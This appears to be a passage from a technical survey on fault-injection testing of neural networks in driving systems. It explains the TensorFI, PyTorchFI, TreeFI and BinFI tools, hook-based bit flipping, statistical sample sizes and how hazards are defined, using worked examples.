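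TensorFI 1's main drawback was its slow speed. Because the copied operators ran in Python, injection added 21 to 131 times the normal running time, and 77 times on average. For ResNet, a deep image classifier, 50 predictions took 300 seconds instead of about 4. Most campaigns of 10,000 faults still finished in three to four hours, and the slowest took less than 16, but these networks were small by today's standards.

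### Splitting the network at a layer

By default, TensorFlow 2 executes operations immediately instead of building a graph first, so TensorFI 1's method no longer worked. TensorFI 2 uses Keras, TensorFlow's interface for building networks layer by layer. It corrupts a layer's weights by reading them, changing some and writing them back before the network runs.

An injector can corrupt a layer's output only during the run, because the values do not exist beforehand. TensorFI 2 therefore splits the calculation in two. One Keras function runs the network on the input up to the chosen layer. The tool then corrupts that layer's output and passes it to a second function, which runs the remaining layers.

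TensorFI 2 also lets the tester choose the bit position and the number of values to corrupt. Injecting into layer outputs added about 35 times the normal running time, less than half of TensorFI 1's average overhead.

Narayanan and colleagues made 1.3 million injections with the injector in ten programs. Flips in layer outputs caused more silent corruption than flips in stored weights, which the network was more likely to mask. With one flip in each layer's weights, ResNet had the highest corruption rate, but this may not mean it is more sensitive to each flip, because its 50 layers received 50 flips in total, while the smallest networks received between three and eight.

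An average recognition rate can hide large differences between classes. Narayanan and colleagues flipped bits in the first convolutional layer's output of a network that recognises 43 types of traffic sign. With 100 flips, the network still recognised 29% of the priority road signs but only 9% of the signs in the weakest class. No other sign in the data looks like the yellow diamond that marks a priority road, whereas most test images in the weakest class were dark, blurred or low in contrast.

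### Hooks

PyTorch lets a tester change values inside a running network with hooks, which are functions that the tester writes and PyTorch calls each time a chosen layer runs. A pre-hook runs before the layer and can change its input. A forward hook runs after the layer, and according to PyTorch's documentation, any value it returns replaces the layer's output. Registering a hook returns a handle that can be used to remove the hook later.

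In 2020, Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced *PyTorchFI*, a tool that uses forward hooks to corrupt activations. They chose hooks because inserting an extra corrupting layer after every convolution would have forced users to rebuild their networks, and changing PyTorch's source code would have required separate versions for different processors and repairs after each new release. The tool changes weights directly in memory before the run, which adds no running time. Huang and colleagues still used hooks for their 2026 injector for language models.

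PyTorch does not allow bitwise operations on floating-point numbers, so flipping a bit takes one more step. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* by reading the same 32 bits as an integer, which made injection more than 1,000 times faster than with the outside libraries that earlier tools used. The pseudocode below combines this method with a forward hook.

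```
site = (0, 1)      # first input in the batch, second neuron
bit  = 30

function flip(layer, input, output):
    faulty = copy(output)
    bits = view faulty as 32-bit integers    # same memory
    bits[site] = bits[site] XOR (1 << bit)
    log(site, bit, output[site], faulty[site])
    return faulty              # replaces the layer's output

golden = model(x)
handle = model.hidden.register_forward_hook(flip)
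result = model(x)
handle.remove()
compare(golden, result)
```

Viewing the bits of 0.5 as an integer gives 1,056,964,608, whereas ordinary conversion to an integer would give 0. The XOR operation then flips only the bit that the tester selected. Flipping bit 30 and reading the bits as a floating-point number again gives 1.7 × 10³⁸.

A hooked network still runs its normal compiled code, so an injection adds little running time. Mahmoud and colleagues timed 19 networks with and without an injection, and the difference was always less than 10 milliseconds. This speed let them make more than 107 million injections in six image classifiers, each flipping one bit of an activation stored as an 8-bit integer. They used only images that the undamaged networks classified correctly, and slightly under 1% of the flips caused a misclassification.

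PyTorchFI works only with the values that PyTorch can access. It cannot place a fault in a processor register, so the tester has to decide which pattern of flipped values such a fault would produce. Mahmoud and colleagues accept this limitation because injectors at this level can run 10,000 to a million times faster than low-level ones.

Large campaigns also need good records. PyTorchALFI, an extension of PyTorchFI by Gräfe and colleagues, generates all the faults before the run and saves them in a table. Each column specifies one fault's image in the batch, its layer, its position within the layer, and either the bit to flip or the replacement value. A tester who adds a safeguard to a network can then repeat the same faults and compare the damage. The tool can run the undamaged, faulty and protected versions side by side on the same images.

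PyTorchALFI can also choose layers in proportion to their size. If an injector instead gives every layer the same chance and then picks a value at random within the chosen layer, each value in a layer of 1,000 is 1,000 times as likely to receive a fault as each value in a layer of a million. Giving layers equal chances is useful for comparing them, but it distorts an estimate of how often random memory errors cause failures.

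Gräfe and colleagues report that a single fault in the weights of VGG-16, an image classifier, corrupted the result in 11.8% of cases. This is much higher than the rate of under 1% in the PyTorchFI study, but the VGG-16 faults struck only the exponent bits of weights, and the PyTorchFI study used 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. If flips in the sign and fraction bits of a 32-bit number were harmless, choosing among all 32 bits would reduce the VGG-16 figure to about 3%.

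### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network that decides whether a car should brake. It has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(0.5a + 0.25b)

h2 = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.5b)

It then computes two scores and chooses the action with the higher one:

brake = h1 + 0.5h2

continue = 0.5h1 + h2

For the input (1, 2), h1 is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and h2 is −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5. These values give a brake score of 1.25 and a continue score of 1.0, so the golden run outputs "brake". The table shows what happens when an injector corrupts h2 after the ReLU.

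| Change to h2 | New h2 | Brake score | Continue score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | Brake |
| Set to zero | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Brake |
| Flip bit 0 (lowest) | 0.50000006 | 1.25 | 1.0 | Brake |
| Flip bit 31 (sign) | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Brake |
| Flip bit 23 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| Flip bit 30 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 8.5 × 10³⁷ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Continue |

Subtracting one score from the other explains all these results:

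brake − continue = 0.5h1 − 0.5h2 = 0.5(h1 − h2)

The car brakes as long as h1 is larger than h2. Since h1 is 1.0 for this input, any h2 above 1.0 changes the decision, whether it is 1.01 or 10³⁸. Of the 32 single-bit flips in h2, only the one in bit 30 raises it above 1.0. A flip in bit 23 makes h2 exactly 1.0, and the decision then depends on how the program breaks ties. The other 30 flips leave h2 below 1.0, so the car still brakes.

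This also shows how the range of random values affects a test. TensorFI 2 draws its replacement values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. No value in that range can push h2 above 1.0, so a tester who used only random replacements at h2 would record a corruption rate of zero, however many faults they injected.

In h1, by contrast, the danger is a value that is too small. Setting h1 to zero gives a brake score of 0.25 and a continue score of 0.5, so the car continues. Flipping the sign bit or any of exponent bits 24 to 29 has the same effect, because each of these seven flips, out of 32 possible, reduces h1 to 0.25 or less. A random value between 0 and 1 falls below 0.5 half the time, so random replacement is more harmful at h1 than a random bit flip. Large networks usually behave more like h2, because losing one of several thousand activations barely changes a score, whereas a single enormous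 value can outweigh all the others.

The effect of a corrupted weight also depends on the input. Suppose bit 23 flips in the weight that connects b to h2, doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0. For the input (1, 2), h2 rises to 1.5 and the car continues. For the input (2, 1), h2 stays at 0, so the network masks the error. *TreeFI* points out that a tester can apply one corrupted weight to every input in the test set. To corrupt an activation, the tester has to choose the input as well as the location, because the activation's value changes from input to input.

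### Checking the injector

A faulty injector can produce believable results. If it fails to inject a fault, the run looks like one in which the network masked the fault. If it leaves an old fault in place, the network looks more fragile in the next run than it is. Testers can catch most of these mistakes with a few checks before and during a campaign.

The golden run has to be reproducible, but PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that results can differ between releases, between platforms, and between a CPU and a GPU. They can even differ between runs on the same machine. The library that performs convolutions on NVIDIA's GPUs can time several algorithms and use the fastest, which may change from run to run because the timings vary slightly. Different algorithms may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example,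 (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, but 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1.

Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change a decision when two scores are close, and testers would then wrongly attribute the change to the injected fault. Testers can fix the random seeds, switch off the timing feature and tell PyTorch to use deterministic algorithms. PyTorch then raises an error if an operation has no deterministic version. These settings may slow the network down. Testers can also repeat the golden run several times, on the same machine and with the same batch size as the faulty runs, to confirm that the outputs match.

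The instrumented network should produce the same values as the original when no fault is injected. Checking this matters most for a tool like TensorFI 1, which runs its own Python version of each operator, so a mistake in one of them would affect every injection. Its "none" fault type makes the comparison easy. With hooks, the tester can run the same check by registering a function that copies the output and returns it unchanged. Comparing the values after each layer is better than comparing only the final decision, because the network can mask an injector's mistake just as it masks a fault.

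Narayanan and colleagues also checked whether TensorFI 2 works the same way with all three of Keras's methods for defining a network. They defined one digit classifier with each method and injected the same numbers of bit flips into each version. With 10 flips, the corruption rates were 8.8%, 8.2% and 9.1%, and with 100 flips they were 44.8%, 45.9% and 44.2%. The similar rates suggest that TensorFI 2 handles the three definitions alike, although this check could not reveal a mistake that affects all of them equally.

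The tester also needs to confirm that the intended bit changed, by comparing the bits of the value before and after the injection. They should differ only at the chosen position. Checking the final output instead is unreliable. In the worked example, flipping the lowest bit of h2 changes h2, but rounding in 32-bit arithmetic removes the difference, so both scores are exactly what they would be if the injector had done nothing.

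An injection can miss because a hook alters a copy of the output without returning it, or because the tester attached the hook to a layer that the network skips for that input. If a fifth of the injections miss and the tester counts them as masked, a true corruption rate of 1% will appear as 0.8%. Before injecting, PyTorchFI runs the network on a dummy input to record the number and shape of its layers, so it can check that a requested location exists. Narayanan and colleagues had to leave ResNet out of some results because bugs in TensorFI 2 prevented injection into certain layers.

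A fault with a known effect makes a useful positive control. With the input (1, 2), flipping bit 30 of h2 in the small network should always give "continue". In a real classifier, changing the output of ArgMax should almost always change the label.

After each run, the tester has to restore any corrupted weights and remove any hooks, or the faults will remain active in later runs. If each run corrupts one weight and none are restored, the thousandth run starts with 999 old faults. *SPINE* (2026), a tool for networks that store their weights as low-precision numbers, deliberately accumulates flips to measure how many each layer can tolerate, then reloads the original weights before the next series.

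Flipping the same bit a second time also restores a weight exactly. Subtracting an added error may not restore it, because rounding can destroy part of the original value. If adding 10⁸ to a weight of 0.5 gives 10⁸ after rounding, subtracting 10⁸ leaves 0. Comparing a checksum of all the weights before and after each run catches weights that were not restored, and a golden run at the end of the campaign should match the one at the start.

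Finally, the injector should log every run, including those with masked faults. PyTorchALFI records the location and bit of each fault, the value before and after, and whether the bit went from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. It also records any infinite or undefined values that appear inside the network and saves the campaign's settings. If the log also includes the random seed and software version, another engineer can rerun the one fault in 10,000 that made the car continue and trace the error layer by layer.

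## Deciding what counts as unsafe and how many faults to inject

The tester has to decide which of the effects recorded in a fault-injection campaign count as failures, and the reported failure rate depends on that choice. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that works with more than 250 car models. It injected 1,000 random faults, each flipping two bits of one weight, and ran the faulty system in a driving simulator. The car crossed a lane line in 23.4% of runs, entered a hazardous state in 2.6% and had an accident in 0.1%.

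### Outcome classes

Five classes cover most campaigns.

| Class | What happens | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The output matches the golden run | The steering command is identical |
| Harmless corruption | The output changes, but stays within a tolerance the tester has set | The steering angle shifts by 0.1 degrees |
| Critical corruption | The output changes by more than the tolerance, without any warning | The network labels a truck "bird" |
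| Crash or hang | The network delivers no output, or delivers it too late | The camera software stops |
| Hazard | The vehicle enters a state that can lead to harm | The car leaves its lane at speed |

A hazard is a state of the vehicle, whereas the other classes describe the network's output. A critical corruption may not cause a hazard, and a program crash may cause one, so testers should record both the output class and whether a hazard occurred for every run.

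*ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) sorts errors by whether the system can detect them and whether it can recover from them. It focuses on silent corruption, which the system can neither detect nor recover from.

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, made 5,000 random injections into driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu. They report that the systems crashed or hung in 7.35% of injections, and they expect a car's backup systems to handle these failures. Whether such runs count as safe therefore depends on how well the backup works. Similarly, OpenPilot handed control back to the driver in 21.4% of Schmedding and colleagues' random-fault runs, which is safe only if the driver is paying attention.

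Testers also need to know how often the system misbehaves without injected faults. OpenPilot crossed a lane line in 10% of its fault-free runs, so the faults account for only about 13 of the 23.4 percentage points. A later study of the same system, *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that the car strayed dangerously from its lane in 1% of simulations with randomly placed faults, the same rate as without any fault.

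### Changed labels and lost confidence

For classifiers, the simplest rule is to count every changed label as a failure. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule and noted that they did not separate the safety-critical cases. If a fault changes "truck" to "bus", a planner that brakes for both will behave the same way, but if it changes "truck" to "bird", the car may drive on. Before a campaign, testers can mark which label changes would alter what the car does.

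A fault can also do damage without changing the label. In the small braking network from the previous section, the "brake" score normally exceeds the "continue" score by 0.25. If a fault replaces h2 with 0.99, the network still chooses "brake", but by only 0.005. A slight change in the next camera image could then reverse the decision, and a planner that ignores low-confidence detections might already disregard the result. Li and colleagues' confidence-score criteria would catch some of these cases.

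### Steering angles

A model that outputs a steering angle has no built-in definition of failure, so the tester has to choose how large a deviation counts as one. The usual thresholds are 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees. Suppose four faults shift the angle by 10, 20, 45 and 130 degrees. The corruption rate is 75% at the 15-degree threshold, 50% at 30 degrees, and 25% at 60 or 120 degrees.

None of these thresholds marks a natural boundary between safe and unsafe. Even without faults, the output of the comma.ai model that Chen and colleagues tested differed from the recorded steering angle by an average of 12.64 degrees per frame, so a 15-degree shift caused by a fault is not much larger than the model's normal error.

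The danger also depends on speed and duration. Jha and colleagues describe a car's motion with a simple model in which the heading changes at a rate of

v × tan(φ) / L

where v is the speed, φ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles. If the steering wheel turns 15 degrees and the steering ratio is 15 to 1, the front wheels turn by 1 degree. For a car with L = 2.8 metres at 33.5 metres per second, roughly the speed limit on a US freeway, holding that angle for one second moves the car about 3.5 metres sideways, or one lane. At 2 metres per second, the same error moves it about a centimetre. If the error lasts for only one frame at 30 frames per second, the freeway car moves about 4 millimetres before the next command can correct it.

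A threshold can also make a protected network look safer than it is. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) tests a safeguard that limits the range of values inside a network, using the same four thresholds for two steering models. It reports no deviations above 120 degrees in the protected comma.ai model, although a few smaller ones remained. Someone who used only that threshold, the highest of the four, would conclude that the protection was perfect. The other model, Dave, gives its angle in radians rather than degrees, so an output error of 1 means 57 degrees in Dave but only 1 degree in the comma.ai model.

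### From a wrong output to a hazard

Judging a hazard requires a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Jha and colleagues define a safety margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is positive, both along the road and sideways. They count the lane's edges as obstacles, so leaving the lane is a hazard too.

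Suppose a car travels at 33.5 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 120 metres away and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs about 112 metres to stop, so the margin δ is about 8 metres. If a fault makes the car speed up to 35 metres per second, it needs 122.5 metres to stop, and δ is negative even without counting the distance covered while speeding up. With the obstacle 200 metres away, the same fault would leave a margin of more than 70 metres.

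Schmedding and colleagues instead use two rules to define a hazard. The car is in a hazard if it is closing on the vehicle ahead and the gap divided by the car's speed falls below a set number of seconds, or if it is driving above a set speed and goes more than a set distance, for example 0.1 metres, out of its lane. These rules also contain thresholds, but engineers can relate them to braking distances and lane widths more easily than they can relate a change in a network's output to harm.

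The share of hazards that lead to accidents depends on the rest of the system. Schmedding and colleagues also tested Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives without human supervision. Random faults caused hazards in 5.9% of its runs, and all of those runs ended in accidents. In OpenPilot, which has safety checks and a driver to fall back on, 2.6% of runs had hazards but only 0.1% had accidents.

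Simulating every fault in a moving vehicle takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Hegde and colleagues use a two-stage method called TIARA. It combines fault injection in the neural network with a commercial driving-scenario generator to estimate the effects on the vehicle.

### How many faults to inject

Testers can rarely inject every possible fault, so they inject a random sample. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, objected that published studies of this kind never quantified the confidence in their results. They proposed a formula for calculating the error and the number of injections needed, and it became the standard.

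Let N be the number of possible faults and p the unknown share of them that cause a failure. The tester injects n different faults, chosen at random, and measures the share that fail. If many testers did the same, their results would scatter around p with a standard deviation of

√[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

The term p(1 − p)/n is the variance of a proportion estimated from n independent yes-or-no trials. The factor (N − n)/(N − 1) corrects for sampling without repeats from a finite set of N faults. It is zero when n equals N, because injecting every fault gives p exactly.

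For a large sample, the results roughly follow a normal distribution, so 95% of them lie within t = 1.96 standard deviations of p. For 99% confidence, t is about 2.58. Setting the margin of error e equal to t standard deviations and solving for n gives

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

The tester doesn't know p in advance. Since p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, assuming that value gives a sample large enough for any p.

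OpenPilot's neural network, Supercombo, has 5,811,616 weights of 32 bits each, so it has 185,971,712 possible single-bit faults. At 95% confidence, t² p(1 − p) = 1.96² × 0.25 = 0.9604, and the formula gives the following sample sizes.

| Margin of error | Injections needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | About 385 |
| 3 percentage points | About 1,070 |
| 1 percentage point | About 9,600 |
| 0.1 percentage points | About 955,000 |

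Cutting the margin of error to a third takes nine times as many injections. The size of the network hardly affects the number needed. Even with only 100,000 possible faults, a margin of 3 percentage points would take about 1,060 injections. This makes the method attractive for large networks and explains why 1,000 random injections became common practice.

The formula assumes independent trials, an assumption testers can easily overlook when they run each fault on many images. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), each experiment applied 500 fault configurations to 1,000 images each, giving 500,000 results but only 500 independent choices of fault. If one corrupted weight ruins the results for all 1,000 images, those failures count as one independent trial.

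### Why an average can miss a disaster

A margin of 3 percentage points is useful if the failure rate is 20%, but not if it is 0.01%. To estimate a rate of 0.01% to within a tenth of its value, a tester would need a margin of 0.001 percentage points and about 3.8 million injections, even with the correct p in the formula.

In the OpenPilot results, 1,000 injections give a margin of about 1 percentage point for the hazard rate of 2.6%, which is better than the planned 3 because p is far from 0.5. The accident rate of 0.1% is based on a single accident. An exact calculation puts the true rate between 0.0025% and 0.56%, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. Schmedding and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 random injections have little chance of finding the rare faults that cause catastrophes.

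None of Jha and colleagues' 5,000 random injections caused a hazard. Of the single-bit injections, 1.93% silently corrupted throttle, brake or steering commands, but the driving systems recovered every time.

Zero failures do not mean a failure rate of zero. If a share p of faults is dangerous, n independent injections will all miss them with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

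p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 5,000 injections, the bound is about 0.06%. Jha and colleagues tested other systems and mostly other kinds of fault, so their result does not apply to Supercombo's weights. But if 5,000 random single-bit flips in Supercombo had also caused no hazard, up to 0.06% of its 186 million bits, or about 110,000, could still be dangerous.

If only 1,000 of the bits were dangerous, a campaign of 5,000 injections would have less than a 3% chance of hitting one. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 are dangerous would require about 5.5 million injections, none of which causes a hazard. At one minute per simulated drive, this would take a single simulator more than ten years. Testers therefore use guided search to look for rare dangerous faults.

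Still, a bound of 0.06% may be good enough for some purposes. If memory errors flipped 10,000 of these bits per billion hours, with every bit equally likely to flip, at most 6 of the flips would be dangerous, which is below the automotive limit of 10. With 100,000 flips, up to 60 could be dangerous. The bound does not cover attackers, who would not choose bits at random.

The bound covers only the conditions tested in the campaign. Zhao and colleagues found that the same corruption can have very different results in different driving situations, so 5,000 injections on an empty road give little information about heavy traffic. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues point out in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* that, for transient faults, N must also account for every moment at which a fault could strike.

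### Sampling by layer and bit

An average over the whole network also hides which parts are weak. Ruospo and colleagues (2023) warn against using one random sample both to estimate the overall failure rate and to rank layers or bits. The sample is large enough to estimate the overall rate, but only a small part of it falls in each layer.

They demonstrated this on ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers, by testing every possible stuck bit in its weights. Testing all 17,174,144 faults took about 37 days. For an error margin of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence, the standard formula required 16,625 injections. Of these, 27 fell in the first layer, so the margin there could be as wide as 25 points. The margin averaged 1.57 points across all layers, which is above the target. For a larger network, MobileNetV2, the average was 3.28 points.

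The remedy is stratified sampling, which divides the faults into groups and draws a separate sample from each. Researchers have used it in fault injection for decades, and Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) developed statistical methods for it in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*. Ruospo and colleagues treat each bit position in each layer as a group, assuming that flipping a given bit, such as the lowest, is about equally risky for every weight in a layer. The tester then averages the groups' failure rates, weighting each by the group's share of all possible faults, to get the network's overall failure rate.

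Applying the formula to every group separately takes many injections. ResNet-20 has 20 layers and 32 bit positions, which makes 640 groups. Together they required 4,885,760 injections, or 28% of all possible faults. Most of these injections targeted bits that hardly ever cause a failure.

Ruospo and colleagues replaced the conservative p = 0.5 with an estimate for each bit position. They calculated how much flipping the bit at that position changes the network's weights on average, and scaled the results so that the smallest change gave p = 0 and the largest gave p = 0.5. This cut the campaign to 207,837 injections, or 1.21% of the faults, with an average error margin of 0.08 points against the exhaustive results. For MobileNetV2, the same method required injecting 0.55% of the 141 million faults.

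The method injects no faults at a bit position with p = 0, so it assumes without testing that the position is harmless. That assumption is safe for the lowest fraction bit of a 32-bit number, but riskier for formats in which every bit matters.

Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023), in *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks Exploiting Statistical Fault Injections*, reached similar conclusions for U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image. Random sampling and a badly designed statistical campaign both missed some of U-Net's critical features. A properly designed campaign measured the risk for each layer and bit by injecting 0.07% of the possible faults.

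### Sampling by value

The effect of a bit flip depends on the original value, so a group of faults that covers one bit position in one layer still mixes harmless and damaging faults. *TreeFI* separates them by dividing each group into intervals of original values within which flips have similar effects.

The method first runs the fault-free network and records how often each value occurs in each layer. For weights, it can read the values directly from the model. A regression tree, a simple algorithm that splits a range wherever a chosen quantity changes sharply, then finds the intervals. The quantity here is only how much a bit flip changes the number, so this step requires no injections. Each bit position in each layer gets at most about 15 intervals.

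Each interval k then receives a risk score rₖ between 0 and 1, which serves as a rough guess at the chance of failure. In the main setting for activations, the score is 0.5 when a flip typically changes a value by ten times the largest normal value in the layer. Larger changes push it towards 1 and smaller ones towards 0. The number of injections nₖ in the interval follows the rule

nₖ ∝ Wₖ √( rₖ(1 − rₖ) )

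where Wₖ is the share of values that fall in the interval. The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability rₖ. Common intervals and those with an uncertain outcome therefore receive the most injections.

The table shows a made-up example with 1,000 injections in one bit position of one layer.

| Share of values | Risk score | Injections | Failures | Failure rate |
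|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 486 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 35% | 0.5 | 473 | 95 | 20.1% |
| 5% | 0.9 | 41 | 33 | 80.5% |

Of the 1,000 injections, 133 cause a failure, but this rate of 13.3% is too high an estimate because the sample contains too many values from the middle interval. Weighting each interval's failure rate by its share of values gives 0.60 × 1.0% + 0.35 × 20.1% + 0.05 × 80.5%, or about 11.7%.

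*TreeFI* checks its method against an exhaustive campaign on the activations of ResNet8, a classifier small enough to allow one. The exhaustive campaign needed 9,437,184 injections and *TreeFI* needed 34,934, about 270 times fewer. Its estimates stayed within the target margin of 1 point and identified the same bits and layers as the most vulnerable. Ruospo and colleagues' 2023 method needed 740,354 injections for the same task and took 7 hours and 13 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for *TreeFI*, and was less accurate in the most vulnerable layers.

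The greater accuracy seems to come mainly from the weighting. In DeiT-Tiny, a vision transformer, the two methods gave somewhat different failure rates for some layers, but the difference disappeared when the older method's results were given the same weights. The time savings come from the allocation rule, which depends on sensible risk scores. Of 88 combinations of settings tried on ResNet8, 60 kept the error within 1 point, and most of the rest pushed the scores too sharply towards 0 or 1.

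The largest reduction was for activations in DeiT-Small, a bigger version of the same transformer. The number of injections required fell from 1,749,489 to 24,254, a factor of 72.1. The average reduction for activations across the five networks tested was a factor of 44.9. The baseline makes these reductions look somewhat larger, because Ruospo and colleagues designed it for weights and it is less suited to activations. For weights, the reductions ranged from a factor of 6.4 to a factor of 17.9.

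*TreeFI* estimates the failure rate for a given fault model, here single-bit flips in 32-bit numbers, but does not test whether that model is realistic. If the model is unrealistic, a more precise estimate is no more relevant to safety. *TreeFI* also counts any change in the top label as a failure, so a change from "truck" to "bus" counts the same as one from "truck" to "bird".

The method can still miss rare but severe failures. With a margin of error of 1 percentage point, it can miss a failure rate of 0.5% in a layer's most dangerous bit. It also allocates more injections to common values, so an interval that contains one value in a million receives almost none, however much damage a bit flip there would do.

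## Searching for the rare faults that cause accidents

Random injection gives testers few dangerous faults to study, and Jha and colleagues found none in 5,000 attempts. Guided methods use knowledge of the network or the vehicle to pick faults that are likely to do harm. *TreeFI* points out that methods for finding critical bits or weights focus on the most sensitive parts of a model. They do not estimate its overall failure rate with a stated margin of error.

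### Binary search over bits

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *BinFI*, extended TensorFI to look for critical bits, meaning bits whose flip makes the output unacceptable. Exhaustive injection would find them all, but BinFI skips most of those tests by assuming that a larger error never does less harm than a smaller one in the same direction. If E(x) is the change in the output when a fault shifts an internal value by x, the assumption is

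|E(x)| ≥ |E(y)| if x > y > 0 or x < y < 0

Many common operators satisfy this on their own. For example, a convolution multiplies the error by a fixed weight, and a ReLU never reverses the order of two values.

If flipping a bit from 0 to 1 causes no failure, BinFI treats all the lower 0 bits in the same value as safe without testing them. If the flip causes a failure, BinFI marks all the higher 0 bits as critical. It searches the 1 bits separately, because flipping them shifts the value in the opposite direction.

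In the small braking network from earlier, the activation h2 is 0.5, and the car wrongly continues if h2 rises above 1.0. This activation can be stored in the 32-bit fixed-point format that Chen and colleagues used, which has a sign bit, 21 whole-number bits (worth 2²⁰ down to 1) and 10 fraction bits (worth 1/2 down to 1/1,024). In 0.5, only the bit worth 1/2 is a 1. Flipping any of the other 30 non-sign bits from 0 to 1 adds that bit's worth to h2.

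| Injection | Worth of flipped bit | New h2 | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64.5 | Continue | Try a lower bit |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.625 | Brake | Try a higher bit |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | Continue | Try a lower bit |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | Continue | Try a lower bit |
| 5 | 1/4 | 0.75 | Brake | Stop |

After five injections, the search has marked all 21 whole-number bits as critical and nine fraction bits as not critical. A sixth injection flips the remaining bit, worth 1/2, which lowers h2 to 0 and leaves the decision at "brake". Testing every bit separately would take 31 injections. BinFI made a similar saving in the real experiments, using about a fifth of the injections of an exhaustive campaign.

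In 32-bit floating point, only one of the 32 possible bit flips in h2 clearly reversed the decision. In this fixed-point format, 21 of 31 do, because many of the bits represent values larger than the network ever uses.

Chen and colleagues checked BinFI against exhaustive injection. Their main results cover two steering models, a traffic-sign classifier and an image classifier tested on vehicles. On average, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits (recall), and 99.63% of the bits it marked as critical were critical (precision). Random injection with the same number of tests found about 19% of the critical bits. With as many tests as exhaustive injection, it found only about 63%, because it could draw the same bit repeatedly.

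However, critical bits were common in these tests. They made up 9% of the tested bits in the vehicle classifier and 53% in one steering model, where any error above 5 degrees counted as a failure. The results show that BinFI can map critical bits with little computation, but not that it can find one dangerous bit in a million. Each map also applies to only one input, because the activations change with the next image. Chen and colleagues recommend random injection for estimating an overall failure rate because it needs less computation.

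BinFI's assumption can fail when an error reaches the output by two routes that partly cancel. In one of the paper's examples,

E(x) = 2 max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

An error of 2 doesn't change the output, but an error of 0.5 changes it by −0.5. BinFI would test the larger error and, because the output stays the same, wrongly classify the smaller one as safe. This mostly happens with small errors, which rarely cause failures anyway.

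The assumption also fails in networks that use local response normalisation, which rescales each activation according to its neighbours. In AlexNet, an older image classifier that uses it, BinFI's recall was still 98.8% but its precision fell to 76.4%, so nearly a quarter of the bits it marked were harmless. Transformers also rescale activations, using statistics computed for each input, so BinFI may be less precise on them too, but Chen and colleagues did not test any.

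### Ranking weights by importance

Schmedding and colleagues searched for dangerous weights instead of dangerous bits. Their method, Taylor-guided fault injection, gives each weight w the score

I = (g × w)²

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as the weight increases. Changing a weight by a small amount Δ changes the error by about gΔ. Setting the weight to zero means Δ = −w, so the error changes by about −gw, and squaring removes the sign. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.01. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 scores only 0.0004, although its gradient is ten times as large.

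Researchers developed this score to decide which weights to prune from a network. It works fairly well for sign flips, because a sign flip changes a weight by −2w and so leaves the ranking the same. Exponent flips suit it less well, because they can make even an unimportant weight enormous, and the estimate gΔ is unreliable for such a large change.

Schmedding and colleagues used recorded driving footage to rank the weights of two networks, OpenPilot's Supercombo and Learning by Cheating, which has 21.3 million weights. They then compared faults in the 500 and the 50 highest-ranked weights with faults in the 1,000 random weights described earlier, again flipping two bits of one weight per run. Each fault lasted the whole run, a simulated drive along a curved road in cloudy weather.

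| System | Weights corrupted | Hazards | Accidents | Lane crossings | Control returned to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | None | 0% | 0% | 1% | Not applicable |
| | Random | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6% | Not applicable |
| | Top 500 | 12% | 12% | 12% | Not applicable |
| | Top 50 | 14% | 14% | 14% | Not applicable |
| OpenPilot | None | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Random | 2.6% | 0.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
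| | Top 500 | 10.8% | 0.3% | 29.6% | 21.0% |
| | Top 50 | 22.7% | 0.5% | 62.5% | 18.3% |

The hazard rates of the two systems are not directly comparable, because the Learning by Cheating car had no vehicle ahead of it, so it could not follow one too closely. Its hazards appeared within one to two seconds. In one run, a fault displaced one of the five points that marked the car's path through a left turn, and the car turned too wide and hit a wall.

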